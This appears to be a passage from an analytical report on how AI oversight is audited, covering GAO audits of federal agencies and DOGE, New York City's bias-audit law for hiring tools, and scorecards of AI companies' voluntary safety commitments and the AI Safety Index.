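GAO recommended that the CDAO write a charter for the council and deal with its staffing needs. Bot Mutiny reports that the department agreed to both by email. Its record on earlier recommendations is not encouraging. GAO had previously told it to set a timeline for defining its AI workforce, and the department partly agreed. In August 2024 it said that it would assign codes to AI jobs by September 2026 but needed more money to finish. A year later it had given GAO no further information.

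The department's own inspector general had also examined the CDAO. DoD OIG's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* found that the office was overdue in writing an implementation plan for the department's AI strategy. According to the DoD OIG, the delays left the office's responsibilities unclear and caused confusion with the department's chief information office.

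### When agencies refuse

These audits depend on agencies handing over their records. In September 2026, GAO published an audit of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the program President Trump created in January 2025 to modernize federal technology and make government more efficient. The auditors had spent 18 months asking six agencies which information systems their DOGE teams could use and whether the teams followed security rules. The audit covered data protection rather than AI, but GAO needs the same kind of access for both. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) and its published summary describe how little the agencies provided.

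| Agency | Information on access to systems | Evidence on safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Partial | Six team members had a privacy briefing and four completed security training; nothing for the rest |
| Education | Partial | Five of six team members had signed the rules for using its systems |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Partial | One background check under way and another from 2017, with no confirmation that the person had passed |
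| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) | Partial | None |
| Small Business Administration | None | None |
| Veterans Affairs | None | None |

Bracken (2026), in *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices*, reports that three of the agencies cited pending litigation or the nature of the information. NOAA's general counsel argued that GAO had no authority to conduct an audit at the request of a committee's ranking member, its senior member from the minority party. GAO replied that it had ample authority and had routinely obtained this kind of information, including from these agencies. The month before, GAO had also been unable to verify whether all DOGE employees had completed mandatory steps to avoid conflicts of interest, according to Newhouse (2026) in *Watchdog puts new numbers on the size of DOGE*.

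GAO concluded that Congress and the public "lack assurance" that the agencies had protected their systems. That is the right way to report a refusal, because it treats missing evidence as neither a breach nor a pass. In two earlier audits of DOGE teams, GAO had enough access to reach more definite findings. At the Treasury bureau that handles federal payments, it found that a DOGE team member had failed to secure information properly because safeguards were incomplete. At the National Labor Relations Board, it found no evidence that DOGE staff had used the systems they had asked about.

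The Treasury bureau received six recommendations and a published account of its failure, while Veterans Affairs gave GAO nothing and received no specific criticism of its safeguards. An official who expects bad findings may therefore prefer to be criticized for refusing. If many officials do this, completed audits will come disproportionately from more compliant agencies and make the government as a whole look more compliant than it is. But a refusal doesn't prove that an agency has something to hide, since lawyers often restrict what it can release during a lawsuit.

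An agency may also cooperate with one auditor and not another. The Small Business Administration didn't answer GAO's questions about DOGE, yet in the same month its own inspector general reported in detail on the agency's AI. The DHS inspector general likewise used an internal list that outsiders had never seen. Auditors hired by AI companies have only the access the companies agree to give them.

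A shortage of auditors limits audits even when agencies are willing to cooperate. TIGTA's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) describes an office with fewer staff after the Treasury's 2025 voluntary departures and a hiring freeze. Its auditors and evaluators issued 17 reports in half a year, and AI is one of many subjects they cover at the IRS.

### Whether auditing becomes a ritual

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a deeper objection in *The Audit Society* (1997), a book about the rapid spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. He argued that auditors often can't judge directly whether a doctor or teacher does good work, so they examine the organization's system for controlling quality. The organization then produces procedures and records that suit auditors. These may have little connection with the real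 work, or staff may change the work to fit what auditors can measure. Either way, the audit reassures people without establishing that the service is good, and when something goes wrong, the usual response is to demand more auditing.

Several of these cases fit his argument well. TIGTA found missing paperwork and recommended more of it, which the IRS could complete without improving its data. GAO recommended a process for reviewing the Defense Department's AI strategy and judged the response sufficient after the department issued guidance describing an annual review, though GAO's explanation doesn't mention a completed review. More than a year before ICE's misleading entry for its translation tool, GAO closed its recommendation that DHS verify its inventory entries. The DoD OIG can call a recommendation "resolved" once managers agree to act on it, before they have done anything.

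But a ritual that only reassured people would not have produced most of these findings. The auditors revealed that a council had stopped meeting, that seven of ten jobs were empty, and that four IRS systems had no record of testing. At the Treasury's payments bureau, they found an actual lapse in security. An agency would have had little reason to publish such unflattering facts. Some agencies were also determined to keep records from GAO, which suggests that they did not regard its audits as harmless, although resentment of the extra work may explain part of their resistance.

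Power's criticism applies much better to what happens after an audit. Auditors are fairly good at finding that a procedure is missing or unused, but they often accept a new procedure as the fix. They could require stronger evidence before closing a recommendation. At the IRS, for example, TIGTA could return in a year, choose new cases, rerun the data checks itself and compare its results with the files. If the files were complete but the data still had many errors, the IRS would have improved only its records.

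Auditors can also examine what a system achieves, not just how an agency manages it. Don't Mess With Taxes, a tax blog, describes another TIGTA report, with three recommendations for using AI to make tax examinations more efficient and effective. The IRS can measure the results of that work by comparing the unpaid tax found in returns selected by AI with the amount found in returns selected by other methods. Measuring wrongful suspicion is harder. It would mean counting the honest taxpayers the model selected for examination and checking whether some groups of them were picked more often than others.

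## New York City's hiring law and the problem of missing evidence

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to measure whether their automated hiring tools favor one sex or race over another, and to publish the results. The city council passed it in late 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Most of the employers it covers are private companies, which GAO and the inspectors general don't audit, so anyone who wants to check compliance usually has to start with the employers' websites.

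### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, ranking or other simple output about job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human decision-making. Under the city's rules, it does so only if the employer relies on the output alone, weighs it more heavily than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

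Whether a tool meets these conditions depends on how the employer makes decisions as well as on the software. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) points out that two employers could rent the same tool and the law might cover only one of them. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgment. Federal agencies, by contrast, are supposed to publish a reason when they reclassify a system presumed to be high-impact.

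*Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, analyzed 46 public comments on the draft rules. Civil society groups frequently asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it, and the city did. Some of the researchers had a stake in the dispute because their own organizations had submitted comments.

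### What covered employers must do

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that the tool will assess them, either in the job advertisement or directly. Wright and colleagues note that employers don't have to offer an alternative unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. Most people can therefore be sure of avoiding the tool only by not applying. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) nevertheless describes a right to "opt out" of the tool.

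The audit compares how often applicants from different groups advance. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the selection rates are 60% and 45%. The women's *impact ratio* is their rate divided by that of the most selected group:

impact ratio = 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75

For a tool that scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scored above the median.

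Federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number and keep using the tool, although it may then be sued under other laws.

Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advertisement or one applicant, so the maximum could be far higher.

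### A search of 391 employers

To test what an applicant could find out, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students from a lecture course at Cornell University, trained them for an hour, and had them look for audit reports and notices between 24 October and 9 November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and the job site Indeed. They did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

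The researchers had compiled a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, along with leading internship providers and employers from a pilot search. They removed those far from New York and picked 391 of the remaining 511 at random. They told the students to record anything that might be relevant, then checked each item themselves and discarded irrelevant ones, such as diversity statements and pay audits. Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that took part in the study, also emailed the employers to ask whether the students had missed anything.

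| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Eleven employers had posted both a report and a notice. Seven had posted only a report, which is lawful if they sent the notice to applicants. Two had posted only a notice, which is harder to excuse because it suggests they thought the law covered their tools.

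The 5% figure probably overstates how common posted reports were among employers of this kind. The researchers' list included the employers from the pilot search, which had already found reports from 14 of them. If the random draw selected these 14 at the same rate as the rest of the list, about 11 of the 18 reports came from employers already known to have posted one.

The students also missed some audit reports. Two of the 26 employers that completed the Consumer Reports survey supplied a report that the students had not found. If the other 365 employers had unnoticed reports at the same rate, there would be about 28 more. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because employers with a report to show had more reason to reply. Any report that a trained student can't find in half an hour is also unlikely to help an applicant.

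### Why a missing report doesn't prove a violation

The researchers call the other 373 employers cases of *null compliance*, meaning that a searcher finds no evidence of compliance and can't tell whether the employer has violated the law or isn't covered by it. They did not conclude that these employers had broken the law. The term describes what the public knows, and each employer has either complied, broken the law or had no duty under it.

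Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations for a missing document, and the law's requirements give a different answer for each.

| Why a searcher might find nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but doesn't know about the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
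| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes |
| It sends the notice by email or post | No, as far as the notice is concerned |
| It posted the documents somewhere obscure | Possibly, since the law requires a conspicuous place for the audit results |

To turn 18 reports into a compliance rate, a researcher would need to know how many of the 391 employers used covered tools:

compliance rate = 18 ÷ (391 × share of employers using covered tools)

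| Share using covered tools | Employers covered | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 391 | 5% |
| Half | 196 | 9% |
| A tenth | 39 | 46% |
| Only those that posted a report | 18 | 100% |

This range is even wider than the 27% to 84% for the early federal AI requirements, because the Stanford researchers knew which of those requirements applied. The calculation also assumes that all 18 employers had to post a report. Some may not have had to, since cautious companies sometimes comply with laws that don't bind them. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer arguing that its tool wasn't covered.

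The survey can't supply the missing share because it relies on employers' own judgment about whether the law covers them, which an outsider needs to check. Of the 26 employers that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If those answers are accurate, they suggest that covered tools were rare and compliance was fairly high.

Market surveys don't help much either. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and cite an industry report finding that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. But much of that software may fall outside the law, because a program that only stores applications or schedules interviews doesn't help decide who advances.

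### What state auditors found when they checked the city

The city relies mainly on complaints to find violations, so an applicant has to notice one first. That is hard for someone who may not know that a tool rejected them, let alone how heavily the employer weighed its score.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the auditors called the enforcement system "ineffective". They tested the complaint process by calling 311, the city's information and complaint line, with complaints about hiring tools. Operators misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of the violation.

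A vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that the auditors made only 12 test calls and that the city received just two complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but if they were typical, the city's phone line was very probably misrouting more than 40% of such complaints. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

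The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. According to DLA Piper, the audit attributed the difference to procedure. The department had a formal workbook for such reviews and could consult the city's technology office, but it had used neither. The state's auditors checked specific requirements, and Timko and Schmidt report that the auditors found problems with the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who conducted them, the data and methods, and the public posting.

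Nobody has fully investigated the 17 potential violations, so the true number could be lower. One company may also account for several of them. But a few borderline judgments can't explain a gap this large, which shows how much a compliance rate can depend on the reviewer's checklist.

The 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, so both reviews covered only employers that had published something. Neither estimated violations among the much larger number of employers that had posted nothing, where null compliance is a problem. The state's auditors did look for leads on such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, and they criticized the department for not doing the same.

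Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, while the state's auditors concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement. The auditors are probably right, at least about public documents, since the department had already reviewed 32 companies from published lists.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance and lacked the resources to do much beyond answering complaints. The lack of evidence is a weak defense, because a faulty complaint line and a cursory review would have missed widespread noncompliance. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to fix how it handles complaints, consult technical experts, monitor compliance with the yearly audit requirement, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. A demonstration could be especially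 useful for checking an employer's claim that the law doesn't cover its tool.

But the department declined to research why it received so few complaints, create a process for finding violations without them, or fully investigate the potential violations the state had found. Timko and Schmidt expect more consistent enforcement if the city keeps its promises, but they work for DCI Consulting, which sells these bias audits and would benefit if employers expected the same.

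Enforcement had been sparse until then. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in 2025, and the state's auditors described such actions as rare. The department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that he has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. In a speech that autumn, Levine emphasized enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

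These are signs of greater capacity and intent, but they don't show how much of either will go toward Local Law 144. Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscription cancellations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how automated employment decision tools affect employees. If the study also counts the employers that use covered tools, it could give researchers the denominator they lack.

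### What the posted audits contain

Even a posted audit may reveal little about bias. Gerchick and colleagues, some of whom work for the ACLU, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. Six researchers spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering a particular tool and type of job. Employers sometimes replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address, which removed the earlier results from public view. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The employers behind the other 12 may have skipped the yearly audit or stopped using the tool.

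About 75% of the reports used data from real applicants, 16% used test data, and the researchers couldn't identify the data behind the remaining 9%. The city allows test data when there isn't enough real data for a meaningful analysis. But in one case the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. If scores are random, about half of each group will score above the median, so every impact ratio will be close to 1, however biased the real tool is.

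Audits based on real applicants can also be uninformative about the employer that posts them. Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and readers often can't tell how much came from the employer they care about. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all used tools from HireVue, a vendor of hiring software, and posted audits by DCI Consulting. Some of their results seemed to come from the same underlying analyses. Pooling is a possible and lawful explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue could not learn from shared results how JetBlue's own applicants had fared.

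The median is another problem, because employers choose their own cutoffs. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the 20 applicants with the highest scores, 15 men and five women. The interview rate is 5% for women and 15% for men, a ratio of 0.33. The employer could still satisfy the law by truthfully posting the impact ratio of 1.0.

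Many applicants also decline to give their race or sex. Some data of this kind was missing in 83% of the audits, and in several, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated what would happen if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group. If *s* is the number of people known to be in the group whom the tool selected, *n* is the number known to be in the group, and *x* is the number of unidentified applicants, then:

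s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, an impact ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (45 of 150) to 63% (95 of 150), depending on how many of them the tool selected. The men's rate would still be 50%, so the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.27.

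By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they assumed that unidentified applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a ratio that looks acceptable could fall below 0.8 if the missing data were included, but neither is an estimate of how many tools are biased.

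The reported impact ratios are mostly reassuring. In the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues analyzed, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their audits. These results conflict less than they seem to, because one audit can include more than 20 ratios for different sexes, races and combinations of the two, and a single ratio below 0.8 is enough to count the audit in the 53%.

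Selective publication may explain some of the good results. An employer with a low ratio might reasonably prefer paying a city fine to publishing evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. According to Wright and colleagues, several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also found one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer may have stopped using the tool in New York, and it didn't reply when they asked. If employers often withhold bad results, the public audits make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

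### What auditors say about their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Their accounts help explain why the posted documents are so uneven. The law requires employers to obtain an audit, but vendors often hold the data, and some were reluctant to release it. One interviewee called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles" to compliance.

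Auditors also had a lot of freedom once they got the data. The same interviewee said the city gave almost no guidance on sampling, so a dishonest auditor could easily choose rows that "would give stellar results". The city's rules prohibit guessing applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said auditors still inferred them from names. One client had no data on sex and assumed a 50/50 split because the national population is divided roughly that way.

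Clients can influence an audit without asking anyone to lie. Many interviewees audited companies they already had a relationship with, and some also sold advice on fixing the problems an audit might find. Two worried that the fee could compromise their independence. Some employers used an in-house team, arguing that a separate department counted as independent. Other interviewees thought that close cooperation produced better audits, because clients often needed help organizing their data first. Both views have merit, but a reader of the posted summary usually can't tell what relationship the auditor had with the client.

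These interviews don't show how common each practice is, since the researchers sent 42 invitations and not every known auditor agreed to take part. The admissions are still credible, because auditors gain little by describing weaknesses in their own trade. Some also saw benefits that a count of reports would miss. One said the audits had led clients to think about responsible uses of AI, and an employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. Its hiring may not have become fairer, since that depends on how biased its human recruiters are, and the law doesn't require anyone to measure their bias.

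### Requiring a statement from every employer

Wright and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits. Gerchick and colleagues do too, and would also require employers to register an audit with the city before using a covered tool. Such a register would have saved the researchers much searching and prevented employers from quietly replacing old reports. But an employer's absence from it still wouldn't show whether the employer had no covered tool or was ignoring the law.

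The city could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring every employer to declare that it uses no automated hiring tools, that it uses one the law doesn't cover, or that it uses a covered tool and has posted an audit. An employer claiming that its tool isn't covered would have to name the tool and explain how it uses the output. In 2024, OMB similarly required federal agencies to publish either a compliance plan or a statement that they had no covered AI.

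Suppose, with invented numbers, that all 391 employers in the Cornell study had to file. Eighteen file an audit, 300 declare that they have no covered tool, and 73 file nothing. Those 73 have broken the filing rule, whatever software they use. The city then inspects a random 30 of the 300 and finds that six do use covered tools, which suggests that about 60 of the 300 do. An estimated 78 to 151 employers are therefore covered, depending on how many of the 73 use covered tools, and the compliance rate is between 12% and 23%. The sampling error would be large, but the estimate would be far more useful than a range of 5% to 100%.

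Employers could still make false or mistaken statements, as some federal agencies may have done when they reclassified their AI. But an inspector could compare a written statement with a demonstration of the tool or a vendor's customer list. Wright and colleagues would go further and cover any system that gives job seekers a score or ranking, however the employer uses it. That would make coverage much easier to check, but it would also remove an employer's incentive to rely less on the score.

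The main drawback is paperwork for thousands of employers that have nothing to audit. The city could reduce it by exempting small businesses and adding the question to a form that larger ones already file. It would then need to publish the number of employers required to answer, so that outsiders could calculate how many had not answered.

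## Scoring companies' voluntary pledges

The White House voluntary commitments are much vaguer than New York's hiring law, which at least specifies what employers must post. Only one of the eight commitments calls for public reports from the AI companies that signed. Researchers and campaigners have tried to make up for this with scorecards that rate several companies on the same questions.

### Turning eight commitments into 30 questions

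*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on what they had published by the end of 2024. (The study of agencies' chief AI officers, also led by a Wang, is separate.) The commitments fill three pages and don't specify how much a company must do to fulfill them, so the researchers turned phrases from the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Scoring 16 companies on each indicator required 480 judgments.

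| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them ("red-teaming") | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Make AI-generated audio and images traceable | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do and their risks | 7 | 64% |
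| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

These averages come from the score table in the longer version of Wang and colleagues' paper. A few individual scores differ in the published version.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgments, or 76%, which they call substantial. But two people answering yes or no by coin flip would agree about half the time, so 76% is only about midway between chance and perfect agreement. The whole team settled the other 117 judgments by discussion. Disputed judgments averaged about seven per company, while the top two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, finished one point apart.

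The researchers counted only what a company had deliberately published about itself. They left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score. This exclusion also means that bad press can't lower a score. Where a commitment was vague, they gave credit for constructive steps even if the company also did something that worked against them. For example, Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child protection groups, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

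### Following one commitment to its score

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights, and Wang and colleagues found three separate duties in the wording.

| Duty in the text | Companies that got the point |
|---|---|
| Keep the weights in "an appropriately secure environment" | Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
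| Run "a robust insider threat detection program" | Anthropic |
| Limit access to "those whose job function requires it" | Google, Microsoft, OpenAI |

The 16 companies therefore earned eight of 48 possible points, or 17%, and 11 of them earned none. The 22.9% average in the published paper's results section can't be right, because with 11 companies at zero and none above two points, the most they could have earned is ten points, or 21%.

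Some points depended on small differences in wording. Cohere wrote that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools" to employees who needed it. The researchers denied it the point because cloud infrastructure is not the same as model weights. They also denied the point to Anthropic, whose policy discussed tools for managing access without specifying weights. Google got the point for ensuring that only necessary staff had access for business purposes, though the researchers' explanation of that score doesn't mention weights either. Google's own document may be more specific than their summary of it, but two careful people could easily disagree about these scores.

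Across all eight commitments, OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%). Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple came last with four points (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The average company score was a little over half, but the reported figures differ slightly. The published paper gives 54% in its abstract and 53.3% in its results, while the longer version gives 52%. The company scores printed in the published text total 252 of 480 points, or 52.5%.

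OpenAI missed the points for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. No company got the last point. Anthropic had asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help draft principles for an AI system, but the researchers decided that this didn't improve the public's understanding of the technology. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum on safety standards, because they belonged to a consortium set up by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body.

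The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for companies building the most advanced models. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership earned each of them two points on two information-sharing indicators, but leaving out those indicators narrows the gap by only three or four percentage points. The members are mostly rich companies that publish long technical reports about their models, which probably explains more of the gap.

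### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had done what the indicator required. Other Stanford researchers coded many such cases as "unknown" when they checked the early federal AI laws, but here these cases lower the company's score. If all eight points awarded for protecting weights are right, the companies' actual performance could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

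Companies have a legitimate reason to keep quiet about security, since a detailed account of how they guard their weights would help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but they point out that at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points, so others could probably reveal more without much danger. This is a good reply for the insider threat indicator, because a company gives away very little by announcing that it has such a program. It is less convincing for the other two, where a statement specific enough to be informative might also help an attacker.

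A broader objection is that the scores depend more on disclosure than on conduct. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish evidence. The researchers reply that these were prominent public promises by companies that say they support transparency, so it is fair to judge them on what they disclose. They also recommend that future commitments require each company to report what it did, perhaps six months after signing. It is reasonable to expect companies to publish evidence, but the scores are a better measure of how much they have disclosed than of whether they kept their commitments.

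Companies' published claims also need checking, and the researchers judged them more strictly than the companies did. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave it credit for public reporting but wanted evidence that it had shared information beyond what was already public. Salesforce cited its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, but got no point because it had not specified that the program covered its AI systems.

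Some commitments fit some companies badly. Meta published the weights of its main Llama models for anyone to download, so no one needed to steal them after release. The commitment to protect weights still covered Meta's unreleased models, but a score of zero for Meta doesn't mean the same as a zero for a company whose business depends on keeping its weights secret. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that protecting weights made little sense for signatories that largely don't develop models, and they recommend tailoring commitments to each company's role.

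The researchers were inconsistent in scoring commitments that had little or no relevance to a company. Anthropic, Cohere and IBM made no models that generated audio or images, so the researchers gave each company the full four points for making such content traceable. But they gave no automatic points for weight security to companies with few weights to secure. Apple, which offered image generation, got none of the four points for traceability. If it had not offered image generation, its total would have doubled from four points to eight without it doing anything for safety.

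It would be better to mark such indicators "not applicable" and leave them out of the denominator. Cohere's score would then fall from 13 of 30 (43%) to 9 of 26 (35%), and IBM's from 53% to 46%. Leaving the traceability commitment out for every company would lower the overall average by about six percentage points.

### Whether the pledge changed anything

Even a perfect score wouldn't show that a company acted because of its pledge. The first companies signed in July 2023, but the researchers' automated search covered what each company had done since the beginning of that year. Anthropic got its point for safety research for a statement of its views that it had published in March, four months before signing. Counting earlier actions is a fair way to check whether a company does what it promised, but the pledge can't have caused them.

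The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the commitments suited the first group's business better, and they don't think two extra months explain the difference. Their suggestion seems right, since several of the July companies were already testing their models and publishing the results, and may have signed for that reason.

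To estimate the effect of the pledge, a researcher would need to score the companies before and after they signed and compare the change with that of similar companies that never signed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the signatories' average rose from 35% in June 2023 to 53% at the end of 2024, while the other companies' average rose from 20% to 33%. The signatories gained 18 points and the others 13, so the pledge would account for about five points if both groups would otherwise have improved equally. Nobody has done this for the White House commitments. The researchers recommend that companies report how their actions differed from what they would have done anyway, but a company is not the best judge of that.

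### How much the weights matter

Because the total score is a sum of indicators, commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting has seven indicators and makes up 23% of the total, while rewarding outsiders who report flaws has two and makes up 7%. Nothing in the White House text suggests that public reporting is more than three times as important. Anyone can try different weights using the score table published by Wang and colleagues.

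| Company | All 30 indicators equal | All eight commitments equal | Without "greatest challenges" |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 77% | 89% |
| Google | 77% | 72% | 78% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 74% | 74% |
| Amazon | 67% | 61% | 70% |
| Meta | 67% | 63% | 67% |
| Apple | 13% | 11% | 15% |

If each commitment counts equally, Microsoft scores higher than Google, mainly because Microsoft earned both points for rewarding reports of flaws and Google earned only one. Meta and Amazon are no longer tied. The average for all 16 companies falls to 48%, but the top six companies are the same and Apple is still last.

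OpenAI ranks first only because of a commitment that has little to do with safety. The companies promised to support research on problems such as climate change and cancer, train students and workers, and help citizens understand AI. OpenAI got two of the three points for this commitment, and Anthropic got none. Without it, Anthropic leads with 24 of 27 points to OpenAI's 23. The scores are therefore good evidence that both companies have documented far more than Apple or Palantir, but they don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic keeps its promises better.

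### Asking the companies

A checker can write to the companies instead of searching for documents. In 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done about each one, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that their findings largely agree with hers, though hers were less detailed. The Brennan Center also wrote to signatories for its 2025 review of the AI elections accord, a pledge by technology companies to counter deceptive AI content in elections.

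Writing to companies can reveal private measures that no web search would find, and it gives companies a chance to correct mistakes. It would have been especially useful for the 11 companies that scored no points for protecting model weights. But the replies are still self-reported, so a checker could combine letters with web searches, ask for the document behind each claim, and publish the results in three categories: evidence found, claimed without evidence, and no answer.

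### Experts' grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (how well a company is prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the summer edition, published in July 2026, its staff searched documents for evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

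| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F | D | No |
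| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

Each reviewer gives a company one letter grade per domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. The letters correspond to numbers as in American universities, with an A worth 4.0, a B 3.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus moves the grade by about 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades to get a domain score, then averages the six domain scores. For example, if five reviewers gave a company B, B, C, C and D in one domain, its score there would be 2.2.

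The Future of Life Institute appears to round down when it turns the average back into a letter. In the previous edition, the *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI scored 2.31 and got a C+. In 2026 its score fell by a negligible 0.03 to 2.28, but its grade dropped to a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Similarly, xAI got an F with a score only 0.05 short of a D-.

The six domains count equally, although the number of indicators in each ranges from four to ten. Within a domain, the Future of Life Institute sets no weights and each reviewer decides what matters most, so readers can't work out how much any one indicator contributed to a company's grade. They can, however, test the effect of dropping a domain. Without existential safety, the industry's weakest domain, Anthropic's average would rise to about 2.9, or a B-, and the top four companies would stay in the same order.

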